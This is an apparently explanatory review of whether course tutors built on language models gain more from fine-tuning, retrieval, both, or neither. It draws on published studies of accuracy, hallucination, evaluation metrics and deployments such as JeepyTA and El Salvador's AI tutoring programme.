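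The main measure was ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer. If the longest sequence of words that the two share, in the same order but possibly with gaps, has c words, and the answers have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L = 2c / (m + n)

Two identical answers score 1. These were the gains over the original models:

| Rank | Trained numbers (3B) | Gain (3B) | Trained numbers (7B) | Gain (7B) |
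|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 million | 0.033 | 2.5 million | 0.041 |
| 8 | 3.7 million | 0.058 | 5.0 million | 0.073 |
| 16 | 7.4 million | 0.076 | 10.1 million | 0.087 |

At rank 16, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.061 to 0.092 for the 3B model and 0.069 to 0.104 for the 7B model. Each model was trained once, so these intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. The best score was 0.409, up from about 0.32. Moving from rank 8 to rank 16 doubled the adapter's size but improved results only modestly, so the researchers suggest rank 8 as a compromise for departments with limited hardware.

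The change in format was much larger. The original 7B model used the "Solution" heading in 9% of its answers and "Method" in 17%, and after fine-tuning it used both in every answer. But the standing instruction, as the researchers describe it, asked for teaching points at the end and did not mention the other two headings, so the original models may have left them out only because they were not told to use them. The experiment did not test a detailed prompt or retrieval, so it can't show whether a sentence of instructions would have worked as well as fine-tuning. Each question also came with four to six steps to follow and the key formulas, which a student's own question would usually lack.

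Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as one of form and style, and stress that similarity to reference answers does not show mathematical correctness. If the reference answer reads "The pole is at −2, so the system is stable" and the model writes "The pole is at 2, so the system is stable", the model is wrong, because a pole at 2 makes the system unstable. Common ROUGE software would still give the model's answer a perfect score, because it ignores punctuation, including the minus sign. No expert graded the models' derivations, so the gains in similarity could have come with more correct answers, fewer, or the same number.

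### Can fine-tuning teach new facts?

A course team may hope that fine-tuning will teach the model the course's content as well as its style. The best-known evidence against this is now dated. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, the same factual questions many times with different prompts. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

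The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it got more of the other questions wrong, and a straight line described the relationship well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown facts. The formula gives 44% after a model has learned a set of known facts and 29% after it has learned a set of unknown ones. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

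Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to teach a model new facts while preserving most of what it already knew. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell by about 15 percentage points. They then added a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of the model, a technique called self-distillation. The drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. LoRA without this penalty gave little protection.

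The cause seems to be interference between similar names. When the researchers taught the model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A million facts about such invented places cost it 39 points of accuracy on real ones, while facts about places with random codes for names cost at most 4, even at that scale. Their explanation is that learning a fact about one name changes the answer for another in proportion to the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two:

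change in the old answer ∝ learning rate × overlap(new name, old name)

Course material may be closer to the harmful case. For example, a geometry textbook might define "trapezoid" differently from the definition the model already associates with the word. However, the experiment covered only places and their countries.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained only the attention layers. The model learned the question-and-answer format but just 1% of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of its old ones. The adapters in the control-systems experiment were also on attention layers, which probably learn a format better than content.

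Even a very small adapter on the feed-forward layers can absorb facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 new facts with a rank-1 adapter, and the model reproduced all of them. But its scores on outside benchmarks fell, it became less likely to decline to answer, and when the training data favoured certain answers, it tended to give those answers to other questions. Mixing in facts the model could already recall reduced the harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites similar work, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

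Training can teach a model a whole collection of documents if it uses enough varied text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model invent ways to study each document, such as rephrasing it, drawing analogies or linking it to other knowledge, and then apply them to write training text. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 16% of a set of obscure questions after training on repeated copies of the source articles, and 66% after training on about 4 billion words of this study text. Without the extra training, it also scored 66% when the right article was in its prompt. A larger model given the article scored 91%.

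Documents in the prompt had a clearer advantage when questions required reasoning. On a benchmark of company reports, the trained 8B model answered up to 27% of all questions, while the untrained one answered 44% with the right documents. Both figures with documents assume that the search always finds the right ones. Generating billions of words is also excessive for most single courses, and *It's All Training* (2026) cautions that errors in generated study text pass to the model that learns from it. Training and retrieval can also help each other. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), training three models on synthetic news articles about 542 new facts gave the highest accuracy when the question came with ten retrieved facts.

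Even a course team that fine-tunes a tutor only for style has to consider facts, because worked solutions contain both. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on examples beyond its knowledge teaches it to make unsupported claims. They used another model to split each training answer into claims, asked Qwen 3 4B, a 2025 model, five questions about each claim, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. After Qwen was trained on the edited answers, the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 36% to 56%. But it also declined 252 of 500 requests instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. For new facts, the researchers recommend retrieval or further pretraining.

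### Why a fine-tuned answer has no source

Even a fact that the model has learned well from fine-tuning comes without a source, because an adapter, like the original weights, doesn't record where its contents came from. A course team can keep a list of the documents it used for fine-tuning, but the list doesn't show which of them influenced an answer, or whether the answer came from pretraining instead.

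Fine-tuning can make false citations more convincing. If the worked solutions contain references such as "see page 41", SFT trains the model to write similar references, and the model may add plausible page numbers to answers on other topics. Khalifa and colleagues' training with document identifiers could in principle help, but they tested it only on synthetic documents. Lu and colleagues favour fine-tuning for style but credit retrieval with making answers traceable.

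### Models tuned for how to teach

Developers have also fine-tuned models to teach better in general. In *LearnLM*, Google's team started from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Each training conversation began with an instruction that described the teaching in it, such as "do not give away the answer", so the model could learn to follow different teachers' wishes instead of one fixed idea of good teaching. The team used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and mixed its data into Gemini's regular post-training so the model would not lose other abilities.

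Experienced tutors then played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. Across 2,360 conversations, the experts preferred LearnLM, with an average preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro best shows what the training added, because LearnLM was built from that model. But the tutors who had played the students had no substantial preference between those two models. Some found LearnLM patronising or too slow to help a student who was stuck. The study included no real students, though a later classroom trial did.

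TeachLM learned from human tutoring. Perczel and colleagues had over 100,000 hours of Polygence sessions, which they transcribed, cleaned and anonymised, and used LoRA-style training on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, from 2025 and 2024. To test the results, they fine-tuned another model to imitate Polygence's students and had it talk to each tutor about 100 times. The human tutors and the untuned models differed widely:

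| Measure | Human tutors | Untuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Tutor's words per turn | 72 | mostly 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | mostly 3–4 |
| Turns before the session ends | 150–160 | mostly 30–80 |

Fine-tuning doubled students' share of the conversation and made the conversations 50% longer. The tutors also found out more about students' backgrounds before explaining, though this took much more training than teaching them to give shorter replies.

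These results show that a model can pick up the habits of human tutors, but they are weak evidence of better teaching. The figures for human tutors came from the same kind of transcripts the models had learned to imitate, so some improvement was almost certain. The sessions were also spoken, and people write differently from how they talk. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their measures just by following a few rules in its prompt. They did not measure what any student learned, and only members of their own team tried the tuned tutors.

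The two projects disagree about whether developers of individual tutors should fine-tune. Perczel and colleagues think no list of instructions can capture good teaching. Google's team considers fine-tuning for each application impractical because of the cost, the upkeep and the speed at which base models improve. It expects prompting to remain the best way for developers to specify how a tutor behaves. It added some of its teaching data to Gemini 2.0 so that other developers could benefit without training a model themselves. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025) quotes educators who strongly preferred the later Gemini 2.5 Pro to rival models, including one who complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so a course team that fine-tunes has to repeat the training and testing each time it moves to a better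 model.

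## The case for doing both, and the case for doing neither

A course team might fine-tune a model on worked answers to change how it explains things, and add retrieval to supply the course's own definitions and dates. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model can make its answers worse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, to write code that calls machine-learning tools from the Hugging Face library. The model scored 61% without retrieved documentation and 43% with it. It had been trained on questions without any passages, and the researchers suspect that it had not learned to extract useful information from them.

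### Practising with irrelevant passages

Their remedy, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), adds passages to the training examples. Each example normally has a question, one passage that contains the answer and four "distractors" that don't. The target answer quotes the relevant passage, reasons from it and then states a conclusion. This item, slightly shortened and reworded, needs two relevant passages:

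- Question: In which city is the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to?
- Relevant passage: The Oberoi family is known for its hotels, which it runs through The Oberoi Group.
- Distractor: A complex in central Jakarta, operated by Ritz-Carlton, has a hotel tower and an apartment tower.
- Relevant passage: The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi.
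- Target answer: Quotations from both relevant passages, an explanation of how they connect, and "Delhi".

The distractor also mentions a hotel company and a city, so the model can't succeed by picking the first city it finds. In the geometry course, the passage on the area of a trapezoid would be a good distractor for "Is a parallelogram a trapezoid?" because it uses both words without answering the question.

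Training reduces the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, except that the model also sees the passages:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, d*, d₁, …, d₄, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here d* is the relevant passage and d₁ to d₄ are the distractors. These were the scores, in percent, on four of the five test sets:

| Model | Medical yes-no questions | Questions that combine Wikipedia pages | Hugging Face code | TensorFlow code |
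|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned, retrieval added | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, with retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 86.9 |

RAFT did best on all four, though on TensorFlow it barely beat fine-tuning without retrieval. Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format, since the original Llama 2 often lost points for answering in the wrong style. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-3.5 with retrieval and no fine-tuning scored 41.5%, higher than RAFT. Current models read passages far better than Llama 2 did, so RAFT would probably help them less.

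Zhang and colleagues also left the relevant passage out of some training examples, so that the model would memorise answers as well as read them. The best share of examples to leave intact ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test set. Leaving the passage out is risky for a tutor that cites its sources, because their recipe keeps the target answer the same, so the model practises quoting a passage it hasn't received. A course team could instead make "the course materials don't answer this" the target for those examples. That would fit with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends combining retrieval and fine-tuning to teach a model to cite sources, ignore irrelevant text and acknowledge uncertainty.

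### AI-University: a tuned draft and a second opinion

RAFT trains a single model, while *AI University* (Faghih Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two. Its tutor covers a graduate course on the finite element method, which solves equations about physical objects by dividing the objects into small pieces. Llama 3.2 11B, a model from 2024, is fine-tuned on the course and drafts an answer. The system then retrieves passages from the textbook and lecture transcripts, and a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, compares the draft with them. It adds details and citations if the draft is good, or writes a new answer, mainly from the passages, if the draft is weak. Students get links to textbook sections and to the relevant moment in the lecture videos.

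An earlier assistant for a computer science forum was trained on eight semesters of real questions and answers. This course had no such archive, so the team had GPT-4o write 4,648 question-and-answer pairs from the textbook, the transcripts and the coding assignments. Experts checked 200 of the pairs and rated their technical quality 2.64 out of 3 on average.

Fine-tuning did teach the model some of the course's notation. In one sample question about the vectors c and d̄, the original model described them as stiffness coefficients and forces. The tuned model correctly described both as vectors of degrees of freedom, which in this course are the displacements at points of the object.

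But the tuned model was not a strong expert. When reviewers judged whether answers to 80 real student questions were accurate and complete enough, GPT-5 passed on 92.5%, the DeepSeek model on 82.5% and the tuned model on 52%, all without retrieval. The reviewers, four of the paper's own authors, also compared answers in pairs, and the course instructor judged how well the full platform's answers suited the course. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each side won:

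| Comparison | Judge | Tuned model better | Alternative better | Equally good | Both poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned or original Llama, alone | Reviewers | 47 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Platform with tuned or original Llama | Reviewers | 34 | 30 | 32 | 4 |
| Platform with tuned or original Llama | Instructor | 55 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Platform with tuned Llama or GPT-5 | Reviewers | 15 | 11 | 70 | 4 |
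| Platform with tuned Llama or GPT-5 | Instructor | 74 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Retrieval and the second model removed most of the difference the reviewers had seen between the two Llama models. The instructor still preferred the tuned version, so fine-tuning may have made the answers fit the course better even where it did little for their technical quality. The result against GPT-5 is less reliable because the judges could always tell which model had written an answer. GPT-5's answers were scientifically correct but used mathematics that students on the course would not have met.

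The study doesn't show that the tuned draft was worth the trouble. The team never tested the platform without a draft, with the second model working only from the passages. A simple formula shows why that matters:

accuracy = P(draft good) × P(kept) + P(draft bad) × P(repaired)

If 52% of the drafts are good, and the second model keeps 95% of those and repairs 70% of the others, then 0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.70 = 83% of the final answers are good. The 95% and 70% rates are invented, but 83% is about what the DeepSeek model achieved with neither a draft nor any passages.

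A combined tutor also takes more work to build and more computation to run. Converting the textbook took the team about an hour of work per chapter, and every answer needs two models and a search. If a new edition redefines "trapezoid", the draft and the passages will contradict each other, and the second model will have to choose between them. That model could also discard a correct draft because the search returned the wrong page.

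Combining the methods doesn't help much if either part is weak. *Acharya 2.0* (Parida, Dhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for Hindi-speaking pupils that retrieves from school textbooks and uses Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, fine-tuned on 80,000 Hindi instructions. It scored 0.48 out of 1 for faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answers. Some answers read well but were factually wrong.

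### A general model with good instructions

GPT-5's score of 92.5% also supports doing neither. The model answered graduate-level questions without the textbook or the lectures, and most school and undergraduate subjects are better documented. Newer models have since outperformed it, and stronger models tend to gain less from retrieval. A team that relies on a general model also doesn't have to retrain an adapter or worry that a search will miss a page.

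Even the strongest model can't give students a deadline that a lecturer set last week unless someone supplies the date. EdTech Magazine's *AI Teaching Assistants Provide Extra Support for Faculty and Students* (2026) describes how Stacey Smith, a professor at Fort Hays State University in Kansas, uploaded her syllabus and assignments to a commercial AI platform and instructed it to coach students but never write graded work. The platform could then give students the due dates for their article reviews. The magazine calls this training, but uploading a file doesn't normally change a model's weights.

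Web search is unlikely to supply the missing course materials, because many courses keep them behind a login. It is also a form of retrieval, and no lecturer has checked the pages it draws on.

Conventions are harder than deadlines because the language model can already produce a plausible answer. *A Step Towards Adaptive Online Learning*, by Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues, gives an example from a University of Pennsylvania course on educational data mining. Students there build models of how people learn and must test them on unseen data. The course teaches them to split the data by student, so that nobody's data appear in both the training and the test set. ChatGPT was likely to suggest an ordinary split, which is legitimate in general but can't show whether a model works for new students.

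The team built JeepyTA, an assistant that answers questions on the course's discussion forum. The first version, in autumn 2023, used GPT-3.5. The developers doubted that the model could interpret a raw syllabus, so they prepared 279 question-and-answer pairs based on questions from earlier years. When a student posted a question, the system found the most similar stored answer and had GPT-3.5 rewrite it for the forum. If the similarity was below 0.70, JeepyTA either answered from the model's own knowledge or referred the student to staff.

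*JeepyTA*, a set of slides by Baker, one of the tutor's developers, reports that these stored answers turned out to be "less useful with versions after GPT-3.5". But JeepyTA still retrieves from the syllabus, slides, readings and lecture transcripts, so its experience supports spending less effort on rewriting sources for the model but doesn't show that a tutor can do without them.

JeepyTA's current prompt says that the model should look in the retrieved material for answers to questions about the course, and refer the student to staff if the answer isn't there. For technical, coding and conceptual questions, it should answer from its own knowledge. This causes a problem when a student asks how to split their data. The question is conceptual, so the prompt points the model towards its general knowledge, which differs from the course's convention. It would be safer to instruct the model to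 check the course material first for every question.

Good instructions may be enough for some other tasks. JeepyTA comments on essay drafts without fine-tuning, using the assignment description, the rubric and examples of past feedback. In one course, the same paid grader gave essays higher grades in the semester with this feedback than in an earlier semester without it. Students had revised those essays using the comments, so the grades don't show what they could do alone. In a follow-up, only about a fifth of the issues JeepyTA had raised reappeared in the next assignment. That is a better sign of learning, though the follow-up had no comparison group without AI feedback.

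### Putting the whole textbook in the prompt

A course team can supply local material without a search by putting all of it in every prompt. This was impractical when the JeepyTA team started, and they chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 because the versions of GPT-4 available then could not take in all their course material. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more. The Hindi tutor's corpus, for example, has 4.3 million tokens for 59 combinations of subject and school year, or about 73,000 each. One subject for one year fits easily, but the whole curriculum is too long for most models.

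Search has a large advantage on cost unless the provider gives a discount for repeated text. Suppose that input costs $1 per million tokens and that a search returns five passages of 1,500 tokens:

| | Whole textbook | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of course material per question | 73,000 | 7,500 |
| Cost of 10,000 questions | $730 | $75 |
| Cost with 90% off repeated text | about $73 | $75 |

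Many providers offer some form of the discount. It applies only to the textbook, because the retrieved passages change with each question, and questions have to arrive close enough together for the provider to keep the textbook stored. Prices and discounts vary, but cost alone may no longer rule out long prompts for a single course.

Putting the whole textbook in the prompt avoids the search step, which missed pages in several of CourseChat's audited answers. Wright's wiki test is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The model received the same pages for every question, and it gave grounded answers to multi-page questions more often than it did with search. But those pages were a condensed version of the course. In a full textbook, the model has to find the right paragraph among hundreds of irrelevant ones, and it could still overlook an exception or apply a definition from the wrong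 chapter.

Retrieval makes mistakes easier to trace, because its log shows which few passages the model received. If the whole book is in the prompt, the log shows only that the right page was somewhere in the prompt. The team can ask the model to quote the book with page numbers and have software check that the quotations appear in it, but they still won't know whether the model relied on them. For one course with a short textbook, I expect these drawbacks of using the whole book to matter less than the pages retrieval would miss. A tutor that covers many subjects will need a search, at least to choose the right book.

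### Who is responsible for the answers

In JeepyTA's first semester, the lecturer or a teaching assistant had to approve every reply before students saw it. They approved 22 of its 89 replies to questions. They often rejected others for being long-winded or stressing the wrong points, even when the content was accurate. The tool's role was also unclear to some students, who assumed that its feedback on their ideas covered the assignment's requirements, ignored those requirements and got bad grades. They complained to Baker, who let them resubmit.

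Responsibility is harder to assign when a whole country uses a company's general model. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that its Grok chatbot would tutor more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years (xAI, 2025). The company promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring, developed jointly with the government, but did not explain how Grok would follow the curriculum or who would correct its mistakes. NDTV reported the deal alongside allegations that Grok had denied the Holocaust.

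The programme now looks less like a test of Grok alone. According to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), the reform began in ten schools in 2024, before the xAI deal, and had reached 1,000 by October 2026. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The reform also includes teacher training, new materials and better internet connections. The World Bank (2026) is lending US$501 million for a related programme that runs until 2031.

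The government's main evidence comes from 171 pilot schools, where 1,198 students took PISA for Schools, a school-level version of the international PISA test. In June 2026, President Nayib Bukele compared their results with the averages of Germany and Sweden (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026). El Salvador's national averages in the main PISA test of 2025 were only 346 to 385 points (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results*, 2026).

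These results can't show how much the AI tutors contributed. El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026) explains that the government chose pilot schools partly for their connectivity, teacher readiness and willingness to take part. Those schools might have done better than average anyway, and Bukele does not credit the tutors alone. The pilot also started months before the xAI deal, so students could have used Grok under that deal for at most about half of the pilot. Test scores also don't measure how often the tutors' answers were correct.

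The supplier has changed too. By July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was calling the company SpaceXAI and reporting that it had gone public and released Grok 4.5, which the company promoted mainly for coding and agentic work. A ministry can't assume that a new model will teach like the one it tested. If it keeps its own checked textbooks and test questions, it can try them with the new version or a competitor's model. If it relies on Grok's training alone, it has no corpus to correct when an answer is wrong, and has to add its own instructions or wait for the company to fix the model.

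## Which method gives more correct answers

When a question depends on a fact the model hasn't learned, retrieval has given more correct answers than fine-tuning in nearly every direct comparison. Fine-tuning mostly changes how answers are worded, and many researchers score answers by their wording, so fine-tuning often looks more accurate than it is. Most of the comparisons used small models from 2023 and 2024, and none used a frontier model from late 2026.

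### The first comparisons

AI-TA (Hicke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2 to answer questions from the forum of an introductory computer science course. The team had 10,000 question-and-answer pairs and 1,500 preference pairs. Combining retrieval with fine-tuning improved answer quality by 30%, and retrieval was especially helpful. The 30% is for both methods together, so it doesn't show which one works better. Other groups can't easily repeat the test because most of the forum data are private, as Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan (2024) point out in *SyllabusQA*.

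Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested the two methods on news that their models could not have seen. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions about them, and kept 910 questions after checking them by hand. They gave one version of each model retrieved passages from the articles with each question, and fine-tuned another on the same articles using next-token prediction. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, answered 48% of the questions correctly with neither method, 50% after fine-tuning and 88% with retrieval.

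Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers added ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text. Accuracy increased with the number of paraphrases for all three models in the study, and Mistral's score rose to 59%. Adding retrieval to this version of Mistral raised its score to 83%, which was still below its score with retrieval alone.

The news test favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage in the search index. Retrieval's advantage was much smaller on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, which were already covered in the models' pretraining data. Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral averaged 61% across those subjects on its own, 63% after fine-tuning, and 67% with retrieval, whether or not it was also fine-tuned. Across all models, subjects and prompt formats, retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 cases.

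Those retrieval scores are the best of several settings, though. The researchers tried one to five passages per question and found no number that worked reliably. On college chemistry with worked examples in the prompt, adding one passage lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 37% to 28%, while the best setting raised it to 38%.

### When the measures disagree

A robotics course at the University of Münster provides a good example of how much the result can depend on the measure. Kahl, Löffler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors*, tested Llama 2 13B on 478 questions that three students had written from two of the lectures. They measured word overlap with the students' own answers using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of their order. They also had GPT-3.5 judge how similar the answers were:

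| Llama 2 13B | Word overlap (0–1) | Model judge (0–100) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.17 | 78 | 504 |
| With retrieval and a tutoring prompt | 0.32 | 76 | 253 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.39 | 59 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval and the prompt | 0.36 | 73 | 173 |

Fine-tuning produced the best score on one measure and the worst on the other. Answer length probably explains part of this difference, because the researchers found that overlap scores favoured short answers, while the judge tended to favour long ones. Neither score measures how many answers were correct.

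The fine-tuned model's training examples also deliberately excluded the topics of the test. A language model had written these 2,791 examples from the slides. They could teach the fine-tuned model what the course's answers look like, including references to slide numbers, but not what the two tested lectures contained. The retrieval system had access to those lectures and a better prompt.

Two teaching assistants rated a sample of 130 answers, sentence by sentence. They rated 66% of the fine-tuned model's text "proven", the top category for trustworthiness, compared with 53% for the original model with retrieval. But that category required a proof or a reference in the answer, and the fine-tuned model had learned to write slide references without being given any slides. GPT-3.5 with retrieval reached 91%, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

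### Counting facts instead of words

A word-overlap score can fail to reflect a wrong date as easily as the missing minus sign in the control-systems example. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues, the reference answer is "The final exam is on Dec 14" and the tutor writes "The final exam will be on Dec 15". The sentences have seven and eight words and share five in the same order, so the ROUGE-L score is 2 × 5 / (7 + 8) = 0.67, even though a student who relies on the tutor will miss the exam.

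To measure the facts themselves, the researchers had GPT-4 split each answer into separate claims and compare them with a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the tutor's claims that the reference supports, and recall R is the share of the reference's claims that the tutor included. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their dataset has 5,078 questions about 63 real course syllabi. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on some of the syllabi and tested it on others:

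| | Precision | Recall | F1 for facts | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| With retrieval | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The whole gain from adding fine-tuning to retrieval came from precision, because the tuned model stopped adding claims that the reference answer didn't contain. It found slightly fewer of the right facts, with recall falling from 0.64 to 0.59. Some of the claims it dropped may have been true, so the longer answers weren't necessarily less correct, though a short answer is probably more useful for a question about an exam date.

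The tuned model matched people on word overlap but was well behind them on facts. GPT-4 without fine-tuning included more of the required facts than people did, but it was much worse than the tuned model with retrieval at questions the syllabus didn't answer (an F1 of 0.42 against 0.79). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the smaller model when to abstain. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4's fact counts and judged 78% of them fully correct, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

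### The course-forum study

In *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang and Singh (2025) report a large gain from fine-tuning. They designed their system to retrieve past forum answers and course documents, but tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, with LoRA. Its F1 scores, which here measure shared words instead of facts, were 19.0 with neither retrieval nor fine-tuning, 26.8 with retrieval alone, 59.6 with fine-tuning alone and 62.2 with both.

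Learning to give short answers could explain much of that jump. If the reference answer is "Delhi" and the model writes "The head office is in Delhi", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/6, so the F1 score is 0.29. A model that has learned to answer only "Delhi" scores 1 with the same knowledge.

Even so, 59.6 is surprisingly high for such a small model with no passages to read. In the RAFT experiments, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B without retrieval scored 6.4% on questions from the same dataset, although with a different measure. Wang and Singh also list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and one this small, 50,000 times smaller than in the robotics study, would barely change the model. The listed rate is probably a misprint, but until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that fine-tuning supplies facts.

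The study also tested a way to help the model use retrieved passages better. The model wrote several separate lines of reasoning from the passages, then read them all before giving its final answer. With two lines of reasoning, the untuned model's F1 score with retrieval rose from 26.8 to 32.0, but with four it was only 27.5. Wang and Singh suspect that extra lines of reasoning introduce more mistakes.

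### Facts that change over time

A tutor may need to know both this year's rule and last year's, for example when a student is retaking a course. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested whether models can learn new facts without losing old ones in *RAG or Learning?*. They recorded dated changes in facts such as who was the world's richest person, from January 2024 to October 2025, and used models whose training data ended before that period. Some questions needed one recent fact ("Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?"). Others required combining several sources, such as which company's share price led Elon Musk to lose that position in September 2025. A third group covered the period before 2024.

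The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Model and method | One recent fact | Several recent sources | Facts from before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 71 | 10 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary retrieval | 80 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-4o alone | 15 | 5 | 61 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 87 | 25 | 10 |

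Both methods improved answers about recent facts, and retrieval helped more. But both made answers about older facts worse, and retrieval did far more damage. The collection contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a question about 2014 retrieved passages from the wrong decade. GPT-4o answered 61% of the older questions correctly without those passages and only 10% with them. Some of the failures may have been refusals, which exact matching counts as errors. A developer can undo the damage from retrieval by leaving out the passages, but the damage from fine-tuning is in the model's weights.

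Liu and colleagues then built a retrieval system called Chronos that takes dates into account. It ranks each passage by

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time between the passage's date and the period in the question, τ controls how quickly a passage loses value with distance in time, and α sets the balance between topic and date. Suppose a student asks when this year's essay is due. Last year's syllabus has a similarity of 0.95 and this year's has 0.90, so ordinary search ranks the old one first. With α = 0.7, τ = 6 months and a gap of 12 months, the old syllabus scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.71, and the new one scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 0.93.

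Chronos also prompts the model for relevant historical facts from its training, puts those facts and the retrieved ones on a timeline, and searches for anything missing. With Chronos, GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the questions about one recent fact, 71% of those that needed several sources and 64% of the older ones. When the researchers removed the step that draws on the model's knowledge from training, the score on older questions dropped to 6%. A tutor's instructions should therefore let the model use this knowledge when the corpus doesn't cover the period in question.

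### Does retrieval still help as models improve?

The accuracy formula for a retrieval tutor can be rearranged to show what retrieval adds to a model:

gain = f · (a − c) − (1 − f) · m

Here f is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a is the model's accuracy with that passage, and c is its accuracy without retrieval. The last term accounts for m, the accuracy the model loses when the search returns the wrong passages.

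These examples use invented values, with f = 0.9 throughout. For a weak model with a = 0.95, c = 0.50 and m = 0.05, retrieval raises accuracy by 40 percentage points. For a strong model on a standard subject, with a = 0.97, c = 0.95 and the same m, it raises accuracy by about one point, and it would lower accuracy if m were above 0.18. If the question is about a deadline that the strong model could not have learned in training, c is close to 0 and retrieval adds 87 points.

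The results on recent facts fit this pattern. Ordinary retrieval added 69 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 72 for GPT-4o, so the stronger model gained at least as much. On the older facts, the collection contained nothing useful, so f was roughly 0, and GPT-4o lost 51 points.

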